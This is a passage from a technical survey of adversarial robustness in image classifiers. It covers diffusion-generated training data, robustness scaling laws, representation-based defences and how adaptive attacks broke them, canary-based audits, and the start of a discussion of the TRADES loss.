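The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, replaced it with the output of a generative model, a program that learns to produce new pictures resembling its training examples. They trained the generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images only, sampled new images from it, and pseudo-labelled them with an ordinary classifier. The robust network then minimises

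$$m\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-m)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y)\Big]$$

where ŷ is the pseudo-label and m is the share of real images in each training batch.

This is a little surprising, because the generator was trained only on the training set. Presumably it helps by approximating what other pictures of the same classes look like, and adversarial training can use many more examples than the dataset has. Gowal and colleagues argue that extra images must be varied and must not just repeat the training set. Blending pairs of training images, a common way to enlarge a dataset, produces images too close to the originals. They found that a blend's nearest neighbour among training images, test images and other blends was a training image 90% of the time. For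 images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture through many small denoising steps, the nearest neighbour was a training image 29% of the time and a test image 29% of the time.

The choice of generator made a large difference. Gowal and colleagues tested five, with a million images from each, on WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers and ten times the standard width. Robust accuracy rose from 54.4% without generated images to 60.7% with the diffusion model and 58.2% with StyleGAN2, the next best. Even coloured blurs, sampled from a Gaussian fitted to each class, added about a percentage point. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, likewise found that, of three generators, only the diffusion model prevented robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while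 it keeps rising on training images.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used almost the same procedure with a newer diffusion model. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then scaled it up further:

| Work | Network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
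|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier baseline (2020) | WRN-70-16 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021) | WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |

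These figures come from AutoAttack, in some cases combined with one further attack. The 73.7% was a record in 2024 and is about six points above the best of the 20 models that Scionis and colleagues attacked in 2026. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still describes the procedure of Wang and colleagues as the state of the art in adversarial training, and extends it by also using the diffusion model's internal features.

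The table doesn't isolate the effect of data, because the later models also trained for longer. Wang and colleagues separated the two on WRN-28-10. With a fixed training length of 400 epochs, where an epoch means 50,000 images, robust accuracy rose as follows:

| Generated images available | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 54.4% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% |
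| 50 million | 64.5% |

The first 500,000 images gave most of the benefit. But training for 400 epochs uses only 20 million images, about 14 million of them generated, so the run with 50 million generated images never used most of them. With 20 million generated images and larger batches, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, longer training lowers robust accuracy, which peaked at 54.4% (the figure in the table) and fell to 45.3% by the end of the run.

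### Larger datasets

Extra data has helped much less on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in a thousand classes. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 44.4% to 45.3% at a budget of 4/255, using a 152-layer network. These 2021 figures come from a fairly short training run and don't establish the limit of what is possible. By 2026 the usual starting point had changed. Huang and colleagues begin their ImageNet experiments from networks with strong general-purpose pretraining, and add 4 million generated images during adversarial training.

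A result on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, suggests that the benefit of generated images depends heavily on the generator's training data. Wang and colleagues got 23.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 with a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet, compared with 21.6% for a baseline without generated images. A generator trained on all of ImageNet gave 31.3%. The second generator had learned from many more real photographs, so much of this gain probably comes indirectly from real data.

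### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate how far this approach could go by fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and varied image quality by using several generators and different numbers of denoising steps.

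They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as another neural network represents them. Lower is better, and zero means that the statistics match. One version of their law can be written as

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+F)^{v}}{D^{b}}+E\,(1+F)^{u}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, F the FID, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last doesn't, so it is the loss that would remain with unlimited scale. Its fitted value is about 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76, and about 0.48 for perfect images. More images of the same quality can therefore lower the loss only so far.

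The law correctly predicted results for two sets of generated images not used to fit it. It also implies that, when the images are good, extra compute is best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With a hundred times more compute, the network should be roughly 9 times larger and the dataset 11 times larger. By this standard, the best network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network less than a third of the size on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%.

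FID is an imperfect guide to how much generated images will improve robustness. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model (2.57 against 3.15) but produced a less robust classifier, apparently because its images covered the real distribution less evenly. Large differences in FID do matter. When Wang and colleagues cut their generator from 20 denoising steps to 5, FID worsened from 1.8 to 35.5 and robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%. With 10 or more steps, robust accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

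The scaling law predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with perfect images and unlimited scale. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their record model took a little over 10²¹. The predicted plateau is imprecise because it relies on extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude, to an image quality that no generator has reached. A second version of the formula gives a somewhat higher remaining loss. The prediction also applies to only one family of networks with one training method, so it is not a limit set by the dataset.

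### When the attack changes the picture

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the remaining error might arise because some attacks change what the image shows. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small for that, but CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that are meaningful to people.

The researchers took the 2,629 test images (out of 10,000) that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. Assuming the three people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.3%.

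An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, and some of these no longer showed a recognisable object. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made, for example, a horse look like another animal. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

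The study is small and its raters weren't independent of the project. On average they did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they got more than a tenth of the originals wrong, so some of the pictures were hard even before the attack. The attack targeted the network rather than the raters, so the 90.5% figure doesn't measure how robust human vision is.

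If a few hundred attacked images no longer show the class on their label, a network could get a perfect score on this benchmark only by giving answers that people looking at the same images would call wrong, so a perfect score would be a strange goal. The plateau and the human score may agree partly by coincidence, since the plateau is extrapolated from training losses and the human score comes from three people looking at a single model's failures.

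### Web-scale data and curation

The results above all concern adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) asked whether more data alone makes general-purpose vision models more robust. They compared 36 existing models, each trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on ImageNet classification.

The study's tests shifted colours, laid patterns of shapes over the pictures, and pasted objects onto new backgrounds. They also included two standard test sets, one of blurred or otherwise degraded images and one of drawings and other artistic versions. Unlike AutoAttack, these tests did not limit the size of the changes or use a model's gradients to find its weak points. The study therefore measures tolerance of conspicuous changes chosen in advance, and provides little evidence about worst-case robust accuracy.

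The measure was attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change. It fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the rate fell by only 0.5 points for a tenfold increase in data and by 12.5 points for a tenfold increase in size. The models also differ in design and training method, so these numbers describe a pattern among public models and don't show how adding data would affect any one of them.

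Curation seems to have mattered more than quantity. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. SigLIP and SigLIP 2, trained on about 155 times as many images from the web, had slightly higher rates. At equal dataset size, models trained on web data had attack success rates about 7 percentage points higher than models trained on other data. But DINOv2 and SigLIP also use different training methods, so the difference between them can't be attributed to image selection alone.

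Quantity and filtering can be compared more directly among CLIP-type models, which learn from images paired with captions. Of two models with the same architecture and data selection method, the one trained on 400 million images had an average attack success rate of 27.1%, and the one trained on 2.5 billion had 24.3%. A third, trained on 2 billion images that had passed a quality filter, did about as well at 24.0%, but it was the worst of the three against the heaviest circular mask, failing on 87.7% of images. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed photographs with partly hidden objects. If so, filtering for quality can remove examples that a model needs to become robust.

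### Mixing real and generated data

For adversarial training on a small image dataset, the evidence favours generated images from a good diffusion model. The best share of real images in each batch depends on the quality of the generated ones. Gowal and colleagues got the best results from 80% real images when the generated ones were the coloured blurs. Wang and colleagues used 30% real images when the generated set had a million images and 20% when it was larger, and Bartoldson and colleagues used one real image for every seven generated.

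This mixing already gives each generated image less weight than a real one. When 50,000 real images make up 30% of every batch and a million generated ones make up the rest, the network trains on each real image almost nine times as often as each generated one. With 50 million generated images and a 20% real share, it trains on each real image 250 times as often. Carmon and colleagues similarly use an explicit weight, reasoning that extra images may be less relevant and their labels less reliable. The real images may matter less as generators improve. One network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy, although the generators had learned from the real images.

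Discarding the worst images also helps when the generated set is small. Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images to obtain their set of 1 million, keeping the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. For larger sets, they kept every image they generated.

The main drawback is the compute that training requires. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on an image. Ordinary training takes the equivalent of about 3 forward passes per image. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about 27, of which 21 are for constructing the adversarial example and 6 are for updating the network. Their record model, which sorts small images into ten classes, needed a few percent of the compute used to train Llama 7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. When the compute needed to run the finished model matters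 more, a smaller network can be used. By their scaling law, a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute, provided that it trains on more images.

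## Can a different representation of the data make a model more robust?

Another group of methods changes how each image is represented instead of adding data. A function g first turns the image x into a representation g(x), such as a shorter list of pixels, an image with rounded pixel values, or the internal activations of a neural network. A second function h then assigns a class to g(x). Ideally, g discards what an attacker can change and keeps what identifies the class.

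A classifier h applied to a representation g(x) is still a classifier of x, so no representation can raise robust accuracy above the dataset limit. It can only make a robust classifier easier to find, and most attempts at this have failed. Several of the representations that Xiong and colleagues recommended in 2023 were supported by weak tests, and stronger attacks had already broken some of them. The methods that have held up are modest additions to adversarial training.

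### Dropping pixels and directions

The simplest representation keeps some input values and discards the rest. Xiong and colleagues advise removing low-variance features, which hardly differ from one input to the next, but the experiment they cite gave a less encouraging result.

Izmailov, McDaniel and colleagues (*Enablers Of Adversarial Attacks in Machine Learning*, 2018) trained a linear support vector machine, a nonlinear one and a neural network to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, but a linear classifier may still give them sizeable weights, which an attacker can exploit by brightening them. Removing the low-variance pixels cut the input from 784 values to 298, but error rates under attack hardly changed, and the paper concluded that the step "helps very little".

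A second cut, which kept only the 17 remaining pixels with the highest mutual information with the label, did reduce error under attack substantially. Mutual information measures how much a pixel's value reduces uncertainty about the class. The result fits the earlier Gaussian example, in which the features worth dropping were weakly informative rather than constant, so a filter that removes near-constant features would have kept all hundred of them.

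Even with 17 pixels, the attack raised the error rate on 3s from 3.4% to 93%. The attack was fairly weak, because it changed randomly chosen pixels and kept the changes that moved the score toward a misclassification. A better attack would presumably raise the error rate further.

Principal component analysis (PCA) drops directions instead of pixels. It finds the directions in which the training images vary most and describes each image by its coordinates along the first k of them. If Haldar and colleagues are right about the dimension gap, this should block many attacks. But the attacker can still push along the k directions that remain. If P is the projection onto them and a linear classifier with weights w sits on top, an L∞ attacker can lower the score by

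$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} |w\cdot P\delta| = \varepsilon\,\|Pw\|_1 .$$

PCA therefore only restricts the weights to a smaller space. It ignores the labels and the attacker's norm, so the restricted weights aren't guaranteed to make the classifier less vulnerable. Xiong and colleagues cite a result by Awasthi and colleagues in favour of PCA, but that result concerns PCA combined with randomized smoothing. In that setting, PCA lets the classifier tolerate more noise, which enlarges the robustness certificates.

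Huang and colleagues found some newer support for the underlying idea. They projected the internal features of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model onto their leading principal components. Clean accuracy rose steadily as they kept more components, but robust accuracy peaked at nine and then fell, which suggests that adversarial changes lie disproportionately in the minor components. They describe projecting the features of adversarial examples, not running a new attack on the reduced network, so the result is stronger evidence of where the adversarial changes lie than of a working defence.

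### Features from a similarity graph

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, set classification aside at first. They looked for any numerical feature that varies across a dataset and yet barely changes under attack. Their construction has four steps:

1. Make a graph with one node for each image.
2. Join two images if the distance between them is at most T.
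3. Form the graph's Laplacian matrix, D − A, where A records which images are joined and D holds each image's number of neighbours on its diagonal.
4. Take the eigenvector belonging to the second-smallest eigenvalue. Its i-th entry is the feature value of image i.

Among all vectors v with mean zero and length one, this eigenvector minimises the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over joined pairs of images. Neighbouring images therefore get similar values, but the constraints prevent all images from getting the same value. Later eigenvectors give further features.

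Now let the attacker move every image by up to ε, which turns the dataset X into X′. No distance between two images changes by more than 2ε. Write λ⁺ for the eigenvalues of the graph with threshold T + 2ε, and λ⁻ for those with threshold T − 2ε. Garg and colleagues prove that, up to a change of sign in the whole feature,

$$\|F(X)-F(X')\|_2\;\le\;2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-}}.$$

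The feature is robust if the second eigenvalue barely changes with the threshold and the third eigenvalue is well above the second. Suppose the data form two clusters, with images in the same cluster at most 4ε apart and images in different clusters at least 10ε apart. With T = 6ε, the graph splits into two pieces, and the feature takes one value on each. After any attack, distances are still at most 6ε within a cluster and at least 8ε between clusters, so the feature doesn't change.

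The guarantee is hard to achieve on less tidy data. With n images, a typical feature value has size 1/√n. To ensure that the feature changes by less than this for 99% of the images, the right-hand side must be below 0.1, so the numerator under the root must be less than about 1/800 of the denominator. The construction also ignores labels, so a perfectly robust feature may contain no information about the class.

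The method works on some artificial problems where others fail. One such problem is telling apart points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, which is very hard for robustly trained neural networks. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about 1.41r apart. If the inner sphere has radius 1, connecting points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41 joins the inner sphere's points to each other and leaves the outer sphere's points isolated.

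Garg and colleagues ran the test on real images by computing 20 spectral features for each of 11,000 MNIST digits and training a linear classifier on those features. For comparison, they adversarially trained a network with a single hidden layer of 200 units on the raw pixels. The better of two spectral versions beat the network when the perturbations were large enough. Xiong and colleagues report this as evidence that the features are more robust.

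The comparison favored the spectral classifier, though. The attack was designed to fool the neural network, and the spectral classifier was only tested on the resulting images. Computing a gradient through the graph and its eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, so the experiment did not attack the spectral classifier directly. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might lower its accuracy, and they call the result a proof of concept.

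The graph may be more useful as a diagnostic. Garg and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on the graph, if any robust feature exists, their method finds one that is robust to smaller perturbations. Meeting these conditions would often require an extremely large dataset. Across the 45 pairs of digits, the spectral bound correlated at 0.52 with the error of adversarially trained networks under attack, after one outlier was removed.

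### Rounding the input, and hidden gradients

Schmidt and colleagues' rounding step helped on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Photographs are harder to protect this way. If the 256 possible pixel values are grouped into 16 levels of 16 values each, a change of 8 can push almost any value into a neighbouring level, so rounding protects very little. With two levels, the same change can flip only the 16 values from 120 to 135, but the photograph loses most of its detail.

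Some designers nevertheless reported high robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from finer encodings. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of bits, each recording whether the value exceeds a particular threshold. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced its accuracy to 0% at the usual perturbation budget.

The earlier attacks had failed because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere. Its derivative there is zero, so gradient-based attacks make no progress even though adversarial examples still exist.

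Athalye and colleagues get round this by running the real defence forwards but replacing its derivative. If g changes an image only slightly, then g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can act as though g had a derivative of 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The approximation is crude, but over many steps it points in the right direction often enough for the attack to work. The same approximation works against most methods that clean up an image before classifying it.

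They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Besides missing gradients, they found random ones, which an attacker can average over many runs, and ones that vanish or explode over a long chain of computations, which a change of variables can avoid. Six of the seven defences failed completely and the other partially. Three of the nine change the image in ways that matter here:

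| Defence | What it does | Dataset and budget | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman and colleagues | Encodes pixel values as thresholds | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Transforms the image, for example by denoising | ImageNet, L2 0.005 (scaled by image size) | 0% |
| Song and colleagues | Uses a generative model to make the image more typical | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 9% |
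| Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial training on the original pixels | CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.031 | 47% |

The first three figures are for each defence without adversarial training. In 2023, five years after this result, Xiong and colleagues still recommended the generative approach of Song's group.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that an evaluation has met hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
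- An attack without access to gradients beats one that uses them.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs.

None of these should happen if the attack works properly. For instance, an attacker with an unlimited budget could replace the image with one from another class.

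### Image frequency

Frequency describes how quickly pixel values change across an image. A zebra's stripes contain more high-frequency detail than a horse's plain coat. In several papers that Xiong and colleagues review, networks use high-frequency patterns that people barely notice, and many successful attacks consist mostly of such patterns. Filtering out fine detail or smoothing the network's filters might therefore defend against these attacks.

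Adversarial training already pushes networks towards low frequencies, with two reported drawbacks. Accuracy falls on classes that need fine detail, and the networks become more vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. One group also found the second effect with randomized smoothing.

An L∞ budget lets an attacker brighten a large smooth patch as strongly as they can add fine speckle, so they can still make smooth changes when a filter removes the speckle. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented a defence based on a sparse Fourier transform, which keeps only an image's strongest frequency components. Xiong and colleagues recommend training on images with a wide range of frequencies, which at least doesn't require guessing which frequencies the attacker will use.

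### Losses that pull classes apart

A neural network also learns a representation of its own. Its last hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers z(x), and the final layer picks a class from that. Pang and colleagues argued that ordinary cross-entropy training leaves the features of each class too scattered for the network to place reliable boundaries. They proposed fixing a centre μ for each class in advance and training the network to put every image near its own centre. In its basic form, such a loss is

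$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12\,\|z(x)-\mu_y\|_2^2 .$$

The class centres all have length r and are as far apart as possible. For K classes, any two are r√(2K/(K−1)) apart, or about 1.49r for ten classes. The classifier chooses the class with the nearest centre, so if an image's features lie exactly on the right centre, an attacker must move them at least half that distance, about 0.75r, to change the answer. Mustafa and colleagues used a related loss that also separates the classes at intermediate layers.

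The separation applies to the features, but the attacker's budget applies to the image. Suppose that a change of size ε in the image can move the features by up to sε. The prediction is then safe only if sε is less than 0.75r, and this loss does not limit s. A network can map every training image onto its centre and still have features that change sharply between those images. Moving the centres twice as far apart doesn't help if s also doubles.

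According to Xiong and colleagues, Pang's group showed improved robustness with both ordinary and adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented the defence with a better attack objective and a different method of optimising it. One obvious objective is to pull the features towards the centre of a wrong class. Mustafa's loss has the same gap between distance in the image and distance in the features, although Tramèr's group did not test it.

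Some losses address this gap directly. For example, Bui and colleagues also penalise differences between the features of an image and those of its attacked version. This limits how far the attack can move the features, at least on training images, but it requires generating attacks during training, so it is closer to a variant of adversarial training than an alternative to it.

### Worst-case mutual information

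Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, define the robustness of a representation without using labels. The mutual information I(X; g(X)) measures how much the representation tells you about the input. It is zero if the two are independent. The representation vulnerability of g is the most that an attacker can reduce it:

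$$\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)=\sup_{X'}\big[\,I(X;g(X))-I(X';g(X'))\,\big]$$

Here X′ ranges over every distribution the attacker can produce by moving each input by at most ε. Multiplying the features by a constant doesn't change mutual information, so a designer can't make a representation look robust by shrinking its values.

If there are K equally common classes, every classifier built on g satisfies

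$$\text{robust error}\;\ge\;1-\frac{I(X;g(X))-\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g)+\log 2}{\log K}.$$

The first two terms of the numerator add up to the information that remains after the worst attack. With ten classes, a robust error of 30% or less requires at least 1.3 bits of this information.

Keeping information under perturbation is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient, because that information may be about a picture's background rather than its class. For example, a representation that leaves the image unchanged keeps a great many bits after any small perturbation, yet classifiers trained on raw pixels are fragile. Zhu and colleagues prove a tighter connection in one simple case, with two Gaussian classes and a representation that is a single yes-or-no value. In that case, low vulnerability guarantees that attacks add little to the error of a suitable classifier.

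Zhu and colleagues' training method uses unlabelled images to learn a representation with high worst-case information, then trains a classifier on top. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, models with less vulnerable representations were more robust. Measuring vulnerability on real images requires estimating mutual information and searching for the worst shift of the data, and they describe their procedure as heuristic. If the search is weak, the representation looks more robust than it is, a problem that also affects robust accuracy.

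### What survives a stronger attack

By 2020, most designers were testing their defences with attacks tailored to those defences, which almost nobody had done in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and still circumvented all of them. Most were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model without the defence.

The designers had often described their attacks as adaptive when they weren't properly adapted to the defence. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for misclassification, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find an adversarial example. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, and mostly used gradient descent on a better-chosen loss.

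Some of these defences deliberately make gradients useless. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which activations are kept, so the network's output changes abruptly and its gradient is a poor predictor of the output a short distance away.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, although designers often claim that their method works best in this combination. Adversarial training can only teach a network to resist the examples that its own attack finds. If the representation hides the gradient, the attack finds weak examples or none, and the network doesn't learn to resist strong ones. Hidden gradients can therefore damage training as well as evaluation. Their examples include k-winners-take-all and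 ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image by assuming that it has a low-rank structure.

A network that uses a new representation therefore has to do better than an adversarially trained network without it, under an attack that has usable gradients. There is no good evidence that the retested rounding and image-cleaning methods achieve this.

Tramèr and colleagues also argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that partly automates them by searching over combinations of known attack components. On ten of the 24 defences tested, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the rest. It is a useful first check, but it could still miss a weakness that only a new component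 would expose.

Little had changed overall by May 2026, when *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* described adversarial training as still robust in practice, despite its known drawbacks.

### Rewriting the training images

A different idea is to change the training images so that ordinary training on them produces a robust network. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, start from a copy of the dataset and repeat three steps:

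1. Update a classifier by ordinary training on the rewritten images.
2. Attack that classifier on the original images.
3. Adjust the rewritten images so that training on them would lower the classifier's loss on the attacked ones.

The labels stay the same. Anyone can then train a new network on the finished dataset without generating any attacks, which takes much less compute.

On CIFAR-10, at an L2 budget of 0.25, a network trained this way had 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.2% for the best earlier dataset of this kind. Training on the rewritten images evidently gives a network some robustness, but less than adversarial training does. In Huang and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained network without any extra data kept 62.3% accuracy at twice that budget, even though its training had used L∞ attacks. Building the dataset also requires generating attacks, though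 only once.

### Features from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produced the most useful training images for CIFAR-10, also learn internal features as they learn to remove noise. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tried classifying images directly from these features. They add a fixed level of noise to an image, run it through a frozen diffusion model, and pass the activations of one block to a small classifier. Only this classifier needs training, and it needs no adversarial examples.

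Two of their CIFAR-10 classifiers gave these accuracies:

| Small classifier | Clean | One-step attack (FGSM) | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack's version of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 77.0% | 64.9% | 77.4% | 40.9% | 5.0% |
| Attention layer | 73.0% | 48.0% | 73.8% | 44.4% | 56.0% |

The row containing the 56% that Yagoda and colleagues highlight can't be an accurate measure of robustness. AutoAttack includes the version of PGD in the previous column, so the last figure in the row should be at most 44.4%. In both rows, ten-step PGD is also less effective than a single step, one of the warning signs above, and leaves accuracy slightly higher than with no attack. The random noise added to each image is a likely cause, since it makes both the gradients and the predictions vary from run to run.

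Huang and colleagues re-tested the approach with an attack that averages over the randomness, and robust accuracy dropped substantially. When they kept the noise fixed in a separate test, the frozen features were somewhat more robust to small perturbations than an ordinary network's, but not competitive with adversarial training.

Huang and colleagues instead use the diffusion features as a guide during adversarial training. The training loss is

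$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{adv}} - \lambda\,\cos\!\big(p(h(\hat x)),\,d(x_t, y)\big)$$

where h(x̂) is the classifier's representation of an attacked image, and d(xₜ, y) is what the frozen diffusion model computes from a noisy copy of the original image and its label. A small trainable network p translates between the two. The cosine is largest when they point in the same direction, and λ, set to 1.2, controls how much this counts. In effect, the classifier learns to describe an attacked image the way the diffusion model describes the original.

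After training, p and the diffusion model are no longer needed. What remains is an ordinary network with no randomness and no extra cost at test time, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test of it. The gains were small but consistent:

| Dataset and network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 84.6% → 89.2% | 55.3% → 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% → 93.2% | 67.3% → 67.9% |
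| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 50 million | 94.4% → 95.1% | 71.3% → 72.0% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.4% → 76.3% | 54.3% → 56.4% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 4 million | 74.7% → 76.9% | 54.9% → 55.5% |

The budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Robustness to L2 attacks, which the networks had not trained against, improved more, rising from 62.3% to 66.1% for the first network in the table.

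On CIFAR-10, the extra loss term helps less when there are many generated images, presumably because those images already contain much of what the diffusion model learned. With one million generated images, the term raised robust accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1%. Training for twice as long without the term had about the same effect (64.0%).

Learning to generate images seems to matter, since the noise alone doesn't explain the gain. When Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder to classify noisy images and used its features as the guide, robust accuracy was 62.6%, worse than with no guide. They also tried adversarially fine-tuning the diffusion model's encoder as a classifier, without generated images. It reached 55.8%, below the 57.7% in the first row of the table, and each epoch took longer.

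### Auditing robustness claims

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) proposes another way to look for weaknesses that average robust accuracy hides. Before training, the auditor creates "canaries" by picking a small share of the training images on which an earlier model was easy to attack and changing each label to that model's second-ranked class. After training with the defence, the auditor takes the canaries that the network has learned to mislabel and checks whether a small perturbation changes the prediction back to the original label.

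On CIFAR-10 with 1% canaries and a budget of 8/255, it usually did:

| Training method | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that puts more weight on misclassified examples. The three methods look almost equally robust by the ordinary measure but quite different by the new one. Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences. The canaries had much smaller certified radii than other images, but no attack succeeded within a certified radius.

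These figures come from images that the auditor chose near a decision boundary and gave wrong labels, so they don't mean that 91% of ordinary images are vulnerable. The perturbation only has to bring back the right label. A network that surrounds a wrongly labelled cat with a large region of "dog" would score better on this audit, which isn't obviously desirable.

The audit would also have trouble with the defences that evaluators mistook for robust before 2020. For the three methods in the table, it restores labels by following the gradient for 20 steps. If a representation hides the gradient, those steps recover few canaries, and the defence appears to pass.

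## Which choices of model and training procedure matter most?

Adversarial training has held up better than the alternatives, but it still requires choosing a loss, when to stop training, a network size and many smaller settings. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, when to stop matters most, because training too long lowers robust accuracy by eight or nine points. Making the network seven times larger adds almost three points, and so does a good combination of augmentation and weight averaging. With millions of generated images, early stopping and augmentation no longer matter, but a larger network still helps. Accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

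### The TRADES loss

Plain adversarial training compares the network's output on an attacked image with the true label. TRADES, the variant that most record-holding models use, instead compares that output with the network's own output on the clean image. The idea comes from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which splits robust error into two parts, much as the bound from Uesato's group does. The first part is again the clean error. The second, the boundary error, counts only correctly classified inputs that an attacker can push across a decision boundary, so the two parts add up exactly to the robust error.

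Training can't minimise either part directly, because a prediction is simply right or wrong and so provides no gradient. TRADES replaces both with smooth losses. In the form that *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives, the loss on one image is

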